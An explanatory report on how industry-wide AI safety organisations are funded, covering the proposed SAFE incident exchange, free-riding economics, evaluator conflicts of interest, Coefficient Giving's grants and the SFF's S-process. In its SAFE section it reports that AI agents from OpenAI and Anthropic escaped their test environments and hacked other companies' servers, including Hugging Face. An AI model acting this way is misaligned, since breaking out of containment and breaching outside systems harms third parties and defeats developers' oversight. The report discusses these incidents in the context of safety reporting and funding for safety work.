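# Philanthropic and Public Funding for AI Safety Organisations That Serve the Whole Industry

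## Why safety work for a whole industry needs outside money

Some of the work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) safer benefits every AI developer and the public but earns little or no money. An industry-wide safety organisation is a nonprofit or other mission-bound body that does this work for many developers and the public. Its users rarely cover its costs, so it has to raise money from foundations, governments, wealthy individuals or the AI industry.

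These organisations do different jobs. Evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, are outside bodies that test AI systems or check developers' safety claims. Standards bodies specify what a safe or secure product must do, so that builders and buyers can check against the same list. Incident exchanges gather reports of accidents and near misses from many companies, look for recurring failures and share the lessons. Makers of shared safety tools publish software that anyone can use, such as test programs or secure file formats. Independent alignment research groups work outside the companies that sell AI systems and study how to make those systems do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared incident reporting and secure facilities for outside testing among the needs common to all its research areas.

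### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed exchange for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The proposal appeared on 4 August 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's agents breached, helped draft it, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July.

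Under the draft, a company whose agent broke into someone else's server would have to report the break-in even if its staff had thought the server was part of a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable. The company would warn the server's owner as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. The exchange would then compare reports to find safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish remedies such as reusable tests and detection rules.

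Support looked broad. The coalition had more than 120 members, although OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when the draft came out, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios of "very little pushback". The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the draft in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) without naming a funder, a budget or dues. SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is part of NASA, a government agency. SAFE would have no such parent, so somebody would have to pay people to receive, guard and analyse the reports. Members would also take a legal risk, because the draft contains no safe harbour to protect firms that disclose damaging facts about themselves.

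Little seems to have happened since. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia on 2 September 2026. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) still described SAFE as "proposed", and the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a draft open for comment. By early December there was no public sign of a launch or a funder.

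Governments have meanwhile supplied part of the service. In October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that these include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies. The practices cover less than SAFE, which would also include the businesses that use agents and the cloud companies that host them.

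Mandatory rules also leave gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, European Union rules do not oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has an information-sharing agreement whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the agreement is closed, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of its use as unclear.

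A sister project shows that companies will sometimes pay for a common service. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared team that handles security flaws in widely used open-source software, and its founding members committed engineers, expertise and funding. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers. A plausible reason for the difference is that these companies run the software themselves and so benefit directly when a flaw is repaired, whereas a company that reports its own accident to SAFE mostly helps others.

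### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot practically exclude people who do not pay. Published safety lessons fit this definition well. Free riding means benefiting from a public good while others pay for it.

An invented example shows how free riding can stop a service that everyone wants. An incident exchange would cost $10m a year and save each of five developers $4m. Together they would save $20m, twice the cost. The table shows how much each firm gains or loses if the service runs and the paying firms split the bill equally.

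| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each firm that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | −$6m | $4m |
| 2 | $5m | −$1m | $4m |
| 3 | $3.3m | $0.7m | $4m |
| 4 | $2.5m | $1.5m | $4m |
| 5 | $2m | $2m | none left out |

No firm will pay for the service alone, because it would lose $6m. If all five share the bill, each gains $2m, but a firm that then drops out gains $4m instead, as long as the other four carry on, which they still have reason to do. A second firm can leave for the same reason, but if a third left, the remaining two would lose money. Three firms could therefore keep the exchange going in theory, but every firm wants to be one of the two outside, no firm knows exactly how much the others would save, and a firm loses nothing by waiting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that developers often cannot make credible promises to cooperate.

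A compulsory charge would solve this version of the problem without outside money. If each firm had to pay $2m, each would come out $2m ahead. A donor can also make agreement easier. If a foundation offers $5m on condition that the firms provide the other $5m, two of them can cover it by paying $2.5m each, and each still gains $1.5m.

If the exchange instead saved each developer only $1m but spared the public $20m of harm, it would be worth $25m, more than the $20m in the first example. But the five firms together would pay $10m to save $5m, so even an agreement they all kept would not make it worthwhile for them. Much AI safety work is probably closer to this second example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that spends heavily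 on prevention may also fall behind rivals that do not.

Markets supply too little safety in some cases but not all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. These results come from a model rather than from data on what real companies spend, but they suggest that the shortage arises where the party that could do the work cannot charge for the benefit.

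Companies refine safety methods that their own products rely on, but exploratory research costs a lot before it yields anything, and competitors can read the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers from this that firms probably do too little exploratory research, and treats public grants as essential. The inference is based on the general economics of research, and nobody has directly measured the shortfall in AI safety.

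### When the assessed pay the assessor

Evaluators, unlike incident exchanges, have an obvious customer. A developer may well pay for an outside assessment that it can show to clients and regulators. But the evaluator is then assessing its own customer, which creates a conflict of interest (a tie of money, career or friendship that could bias an assessment or make it look biased).

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are another precedent, since banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Even if nobody asks for a false result, a strict evaluator can lose the next contract when the companies being evaluated choose whom to hire, and *Frontier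 AI Auditing* (2026) warns of a slide into "rubber stamping". Evaluators also hire people from AI companies, some of whom still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and staff may hope for jobs at the firms they assess. The evidence that such ties distort findings comes mainly from financial auditing, so the argument for AI relies on an analogy, though a close one.

The usual remedy is to separate the payer from the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and proposes that neither companies nor evaluators have a role in governing the fund's administrator.

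A voluntary fund of this kind brings back the problem of free riding, because any company can decline to contribute and still benefit from the public trust that the evaluations create. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers compulsory alternatives, including levies and pools that a regulator administers, but finds little evidence so far on how well any of them work. Evaluators with neutral funding would also still depend on developers for access to models, and could evaluate little without it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) stresses that developers decide who may examine their models and how closely.

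### When a company can do the job

A commercial company can provide safety work if it can charge the people who benefit and if those customers want an honest product. Lightwell, a project that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May 2026, meets both conditions. It repairs vulnerable versions of open-source software for Red Hat's business customers, who want the repairs to work because they run the software and will suffer if a repair fails. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) puts the project's backing at $5bn.

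A company that sells safety work can grow with demand and earn a steady income without having to persuade a foundation to fund it every two years. But people who are not customers get only what the company chooses to release. What it learns about failures also becomes something to sell, which would defeat the purpose of an incident exchange, because an exchange is most useful when every developer learns from each incident.

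Evaluation can also be a business if someone other than the developer is buying. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests insurers, or companies that use AI in high-stakes work, because both lose money if an assessment is too lenient. Insurers have played a similar role before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and the inspection bodies now called TÜV grew out of it. Boiler owners paid for their own inspections, but the association had a reason to be strict because it would have to pay for any explosion. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that this model carries over easily to AI, because AI's risks are global and systemic while a boiler's are local, and because insurers would need clear liability law before they could price AI's risks.

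### Instruments for starting and for sustaining

The terms below describe the main ways to fund industry-wide safety organisations. They overlap because some refer to the source of the money and others refer to its timing or conditions. For example, a pooled fund can give seed funding as general support.

| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed funding | A donor gives an organisation its first substantial money, to build a team and test the idea before steady income exists | It runs out |
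| General support | A donor lets the recipient spend a grant on anything within its mission | The donor has little say over the work |
| Pooled fund | Several donors spend their money through one decision process | Contributors can leave it to one another to fill the pot |
| Contract | A government, company or foundation buys a specified piece of work | The buyer sets the questions |
| Fee for service | Each user pays for what it uses | It shuts out those who cannot pay, and can compromise an evaluator |
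| Challenge grant | A donor pays only if others contribute a stated amount | The others may not come |
| Membership dues | Firms that use or support a common service make regular voluntary payments | Firms can leave |
| Levy | Firms in an industry must pay a charge for a common service | It usually needs a law |

Membership dues work best when members get something that free riders do not. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards organisation OASIS, spends dues on administration, collaboration tools and events. According to its *Join Us* page, members get a seat on the governing board and a vote on its specifications in return. Firms that care what a standard contains therefore have a reason to pay, even if anyone can use it later. These seats and votes also give the paying firms control of the standard.

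Seed funding is used to find out whether a team can be found and whether the idea works at all. The sum is limited, and the donor can stop giving. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, aims its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, at this stage and at "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Its models are aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's deposit insurance. Unlike a new nonprofit, most of these are backed by a state or funded by a compulsory charge.

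Ongoing funding, which pays for an organisation's regular work after the seed period, is harder to raise. Costs tend to rise with use, while a grant stays the same size. An exchange that receives ten times as many reports needs more analysts but has no more income. Donors also face crowding out, where one source of funding falls when another arrives. If a foundation paid the whole $10m for the invented exchange, the five developers would have no reason to offer anything. The foundation could announce that its share will shrink each year, but the developers will only start paying if they believe the foundation would let the service close.

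## Coefficient Giving and staged funding for new organisations

Coefficient Giving funds more AI safety work than any other foundation, and most new organisations in the field will ask it for money at some point. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple still supply most of its funds. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it gave more than $580m to AI safety under that name.

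### Who gives, and how much

The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a platform for small grants. The digest was last updated on 1 November, and many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
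| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient accounts for about $1bn of the roughly $1.85bn expected in 2026, or a little over half. Its giving has more than doubled, but its share is smaller than in 2025 because the other funders expect their giving to grow faster.

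Some dollars appear in the table twice because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. Even if every dollar from BlueDot and Manifund also appeared under another funder, removing the duplicates would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

The estimates are a bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund extrapolates from this to $250m, but by November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, named $200m as its target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out nothing in 2026 and Longview only repeated its 2025 total, Coefficient's share would be 68%. The table also leaves out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies.

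Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, put Coefficient's share at about 71% in an October 2026 tally, close to the 72% that Manifund's figures give for 2025. Coefficient's share will tend to be higher in counts of money already given than in forecasts, because much of the newer funders' money has yet to arrive. Moskovitz also gives through other funds, so the couple's share is slightly higher than Coefficient's on either set of figures.

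### Bigger grants and fewer signatures

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and training for new people in 2024, and $351m in 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of two public grant lists, so it covers a different set of grants.) By September 2026 Coefficient expected to pass $1bn for the year. In August alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

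Coefficient is in a hurry partly because its staff think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors and want organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so on this reasoning a dollar given now is worth more than a dollar given in two years.

To spend faster, Coefficient now requires active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff shortened their investigations and dropped steps that were delaying grants, especially in cases they considered clear. They also began encouraging grantees to ask for more, including higher salaries and larger computing budgets. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20m for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

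Fewer people now check each grant, while the grants are getting larger. That may be sensible if time is as short as Coefficient believes, because extra reviewers would delay every grant to catch a few bad ones. It is too early to tell how many bad grants are getting through, since most of the large ones are only months old.

### Project Tailwind

On 9 September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, its first public call for founders of AI safety organisations. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of funding.

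| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | Not fixed | Set up an organisation with outstanding founders, or expand one with a strong record |

An application starts with a short expression of interest. Software removes submissions with no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI and those that appear to be AI-generated. Coefficient then invites promising candidates to send a proposal covering their track record, relevant skills and plans. Especially strong candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which staff aim to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards. Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission and may close the call if too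 many arrive.

Under the first filter, someone who wanted to build an industry-wide service, such as an exchange for all kinds of AI incidents, would have to show how it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because everyday harms fall outside the call.

Founders can apply for the next stage of funding before finishing the current one. For example, a team that tries several ideas with pre-seed money and makes progress on one of them can apply for seed funding after three months. Coefficient Giving recommends that founders first talk to people already working on the problem, and it will consider paying for a new team inside an existing organisation. To find founders who would not apply unprompted, it is setting up a network of talent scouts and offering a bounty for successful referrals.

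The stages resemble venture capital rounds, but the test between them is weaker. A start-up seeking more money can usually show sales or users, and new investors often assess it afresh. Coefficient Giving warns applicants that nonprofits cannot use growing revenue to judge whether something is working. The same funder may well also decide at all three stages. Staging still lets Coefficient Giving stop after the first $2m.

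The three stages also do not include a handover to another funder. The hypothetical incident exchange from the previous section, which costs $10m a year, would use up the largest seed grant in two years. It would then need a scale grant or developers willing to pay.

### Companies, and shares for malaria nets

Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity. Seed applicants must have one, be ready to set one up quickly, or work through a fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that receives the money for them).

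Coefficient Giving prefers nonprofits but will consider a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. The work must have a charitable purpose, and the corporate form should make the organisation more effective. Coefficient does not expect to fund other kinds of company, but with the founder's consent it will pass good proposals to investors who care about safety.

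When Coefficient invests in a company, the shares it receives create a conflict of interest, because it also funds work on AI policy, and some of those policies could raise or lower the shares' value. In October 2026, it announced that it would give the shares away immediately. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), all equity from investments in AI and biosecurity companies will by default go to that foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a stake. Manifund notes that the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

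The rule removes the direct financial interest in these companies. A weaker, indirect interest may remain, because Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and could give it less from its own funds if the shares did very well. The rule also covers only new investments of this kind, not any AI shares that Good Ventures already holds.

### Four large grants

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160m in July 2026, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient promised $108m outright and made the other $52m conditional on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. If Resolution cannot find the researchers it wants, Coefficient can keep up to a third of the money. The $108m includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution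 can pass on to outside researchers and to shared services that it relies on.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution plans to look for others once its methods, which use AI to speed up theoretical work, have shown results.

Coefficient will give Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI's progress, $68m over three years, more than twice what it gave over the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The donor list on Epoch's *Support us* page shows $22.7m from Coefficient in October 2026, a third of the total, which suggests yearly instalments. On the same list, Coefficient gave about 96% of the roughly $50m in donations with published amounts since 2022. Epoch also earns undisclosed sums from contracts, including work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

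Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, has been awarded two grants less than a year apart. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, dates the first, for $36m, to November 2025. The press was still citing that figure in early September 2026, when Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant". A few days later Coefficient announced the second, for more than $70m over two years, to let Redwood expand.

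Redwood's work is an example of what the funding supports. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argued that governments move too slowly to build it and have struggled to keep staff at their own institutes.

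The smallest of the four grants was also the fastest to be approved. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient approved an initial $10m for it 12 days after the first conversation.

Epoch and Redwood are both past the start-up stage, and Coefficient sustains them by renewing its grants every two or three years. Established groups like these rely largely on the donor that paid for their growth for ongoing funding.

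### A shortage of founders

Even with this much money available, many AI safety jobs are not being done. Coefficient Giving wrote in a recruitment notice in late 2025 that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Its examples included software to stop the theft of AI models, technology to verify international treaties, and better tracking and reporting of incidents. SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI agent incidents, would do the last of these.

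Coefficient responds with what it calls "active grantmaking". Staff decide that an organisation ought to exist, look for someone to run it, and persuade that person to take the money, adjusting the plan to the founder's strengths. This takes far more staff time than judging incoming applications.

Incubators are another way to find founders. They give people small sums, training and introductions before a large funder would consider them, and they bear the losses from many early failures.

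BlueDot Impact works at the smallest scale. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, nearly all of them that year, according to Manifund. It decides on rapid grants of up to $20,000 in about five days. Its seed grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months, and Tailwind's first stage begins at $200,000. BlueDot introduces founders to Coefficient and Longview for their next funding round. It also runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco that offers up to $200,000 to teams whose pitch it backs. The incubator's 50 past participants have raised more than $10m from outside funders.

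Halcyon Futures makes larger grants of up to $500,000 to a person changing careers and up to $3m to start a nonprofit. It also invests up to $5m, and sometimes much more, in companies. Halcyon says it has supported 30 new organisations and companies, which later raised $500m. That averages nearly $17m each, though a few companies with large investors may account for most of the total.

Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024/25 for 11 young organisations, some of them companies, and published what they were looking for. Anchor Research, which tests whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days or weeks, wanted $50,000 to $200,000. Luthien wanted $500,000 to turn research on controlling AI into usable software. TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware, could use up to $1.5m for engineering and another $500,000 for a scheme to share security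 assessments. Several of the 11 soon received their first funding through Catalyze's network of donors, and another fund gave Luthien a grant that covered part of its costs.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Money raised later shows that an incubator's founders can convince funders, which some might have managed anyway, but not that their work made AI safer. BlueDot also depends partly on Coefficient, the funder it supplies with founders. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6m in general support in 2025 and handed over its career grants programme to it in September 2026. A founder can therefore go from a first small grant to a $20m one on money that comes largely from Coefficient.

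### A shortage of grantmakers

Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams, or about $23m of expected 2026 giving per person. In May 2026 Coefficient told potential recruits that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and possibly more than $100m. With one fewer hire, most of that money would go unspent for another year.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post, who had worked as a temporary evaluator for another fund, was not convinced. The commenter named five established groups that could each make good use of an extra $10m, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and pointed out that temporary evaluators move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that Coefficient could do the same if this is easy, and that the other fund should perhaps stop if it is hard.

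A member of Coefficient's staff gave several reasons why a good organisation may still be short of money. It may be waiting for other donors to avoid relying on Coefficient. Its plans may be worthwhile but less valuable than the other things Coefficient could fund. It may have found new uses for money only recently, or it may be waiting in the queue. The staff member added that new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and searching for founders.

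Together, the two positions suggest that the shortage of staff mainly holds back new organisations. Established groups with a known record need less investigation, and some of the delay in funding them comes from Coefficient's own standards and queue. Temporary evaluators could reduce that delay at little cost. They would help new organisations less, since headhunting a founder takes months and requires a good knowledge of what is missing.

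### Relying on one funder

A dominant funder can do things that a dozen small ones would find difficult. Without one, Resolution would have needed many donors to raise $160m, and each might have waited for the others. Coefficient has less reason to free ride in this way, because it knows that probably nobody else will step in if it holds back. Coefficient has also made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff see confidential information about how grantees are doing, so a new donor would take years to learn as much.

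Coefficient is experienced, but its bets can still go wrong. In 2017 it gave $30m to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI is now one of the companies racing to build powerful AI, a race that worries the people Coefficient funds. Another commenter on the forum called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. When one funder supplies more than half of a field's money, its mistakes do more damage and few others have the means to correct them, though one bad grant is not a reason to avoid large bets in general.

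The most concrete danger is that the money could stop. If Coefficient changed its priorities or lost much of its wealth, Resolution would have no funder, Epoch would lose nearly all its donations, and many other groups would need new funding at the same time. A large loss of wealth is plausible. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz's fortune depends heavily on AI, so a crash in the industry could hurt the funder and its grantees together.

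Shared blind spots are harder to demonstrate. Dan Braun, a safety researcher, complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that jobs and funding in the field favour modest projects over ambitious ones. Resolution is a counterexample, since Coefficient funded an unusually ambitious programme before it had results. But researchers whose ideas Coefficient's staff find unpromising have few other sources for a grant of that size. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, list a lack of feedback loops among the sector's problems. This lack makes concentrated funding riskier. Without the feedback a company gets when a bad product loses customers, a research programme that prevents no disasters can look successful for years if its main funder likes it.

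Grantees may also hesitate to criticise a funder they cannot replace. There is little direct evidence of this, but there would be little even if it were common, because people who keep quiet leave no record. An organisation that gets 96% of its donations from one source still has a clear incentive not to criticise that source.

Concentrated funding also has political drawbacks. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Surveys and ordinary worries about jobs offer simpler explanations for that distrust. But such attacks are easier to make when so many organisations share a donor, and an evaluator with sound findings may have to defend its funding before anyone looks at its work.

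Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient and open up more directions of research. Coefficient has also begun to advise other philanthropists. In 2025 it directed more than $200m from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Drawing on more than one fortune makes the funding more secure, but it does much less to address blind spots, because the same staff recommend where the money should go.

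FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail and how to make them more robust, has tried to reduce its risk by raising money from several funders. It secured more than $30m in commitments in 2025 and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum. FAR.AI expects this mix to protect its independence and help it offer researchers long-term jobs and withstand changes in funders' priorities.

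FAR.AI has not said how much each of them gave, but Coefficient probably supplied a large part of the $30m, judging by the size of the other funds. Schmidt Sciences spent about $10m on AI safety in 2025, spread over 27 projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34m across 88 grants, an average of about $390,000. The AI Safety Fund started with little more than $10m for all its grantees, and Manifund believes it is now winding down. The other funders give FAR.AI advice from people outside Coefficient and enough money to keep a smaller team together, but they could hardly replace Coefficient if it left.

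## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and grants decided by many evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of FAR.AI's smaller supporters, recruits about a dozen part-time evaluators for each funding round instead of keeping a permanent team of grantmakers. These evaluators, called recommenders, compete for influence over the donors' money. Manifund puts SFF's total giving since 2019 at about $216m, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, became the second funder. Most of the money goes to AI, which received about $29m of the $34.3m given in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

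### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and describes the main steps in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curves normally slope downwards, since an organisation tends to spend its first money on what it needs most. Each funder draws similar curves showing how much they value letting each recommender direct another dollar, and these curves determine the recommenders' budgets.

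A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives a small sum to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, accounting for what everyone has already given. The turns continue until the budgets run out. Recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves during the round, and the funders can adjust the final amounts.

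For example, suppose a funder gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, $200,000 each. An AI evaluator, an incident exchange and a small group with an unusual theory of AI apply. The table shows how many points each recommender gives to the first, second and third $100,000 an applicant might receive.

| Recommender | Evaluator | Incident exchange | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
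| Ben | 6, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 7, 4, 1 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to the evaluator, which is worth 10 points to her. Ben gives $100,000 to the theory group, worth 7 to him. Ana then gives the evaluator another $100,000, worth 8. Ben gives his next $100,000 to the exchange, worth 5, because more money for the theory group would be worth only 4. The evaluator ends up with $200,000, and the other two get $100,000 each.

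A committee that averaged the scores would have given the evaluator $300,000, the exchange $100,000 and the theory group nothing. Under the S-process, Ben can fund the theory group without Ana's agreement. Even if the funder trusted Ana more and gave her $300,000 and Ben $100,000 to allocate, the theory group would still get $100,000.

Recommenders could try to free ride by hiding their enthusiasm for an applicant that someone else might fund. If Ana claimed to see no value in the evaluator, Ben would eventually give it $100,000. But all of Ana's own money would go to the exchange, and the result would be worth 21 points by her true scores instead of 25. This tactic can work in other cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that people can game the S-process somewhat, but thinks they would be obvious if they did.

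The 2025 round had real cases like the theory group. PIBBSS, which brings ideas from other sciences to the study of AI, got $1,002,000 from one panel of three recommenders and $12,000 from another panel of six. SFF also uses a simulated recommender, whose curves average everyone else's, to send some money to applicants with broad support. This "synthetic mean" accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI.

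FAR.AI's $919,000 included a $719,000 matching pledge, a form of challenge grant. Such pledges made up about $9.7m of the $34.3m in the 2025 round. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the simulation, because each SFF dollar would also bring in outside money.

After SFF has spent its budget, other donors can also use the curves to choose grants without hiring anyone to investigate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of rerunning the simulation with another $15m. METR, which evaluates AI models, would have received $1.21m of that money, more than any other applicant.

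### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended far more money in its 2026 main round than it had told applicants to expect. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $14m to $28m. On 30 September SFF recommended $64.58m, and by mid-October it had lowered the total to $63.13m, for 115 grants. It warned that details could still change.

| Panel | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
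|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic mean | simulated | none given | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14m to $28m | $63.13m |

Tallinn supplied $34.10m of the total, about the same as in 2025. Moskovitz supplied the other $29.03m, which accounted for nearly all of the growth.

SFF created the two smaller tracks in 2024. The Freedom Track is meant to protect individual liberty and prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track is meant to spread AI's benefits and control over it more widely. Recommenders on either track can support any applicant in the main round. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99m, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11m and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71m. The $31.22m for 2026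 is therefore better evidence of which recommenders the funders trusted than of which causes they chose. Three of the twelve recommenders directed about half of the money.

Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, wrote in September that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applicants that the evaluators had recommended received no funding through the company. Much of the trouble seems to have come from new rules on advocacy. The company does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

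To help with disputed cases, the company asked an advisory panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Its early messages wrongly gave the impression that the panel could approve or veto them. The panel may have conflicts of interest, because three of its four publicly named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were themselves recommended for SFF money in 2025.

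On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received an early grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Applicants therefore cannot safely rely on recommended funding until the money arrives.

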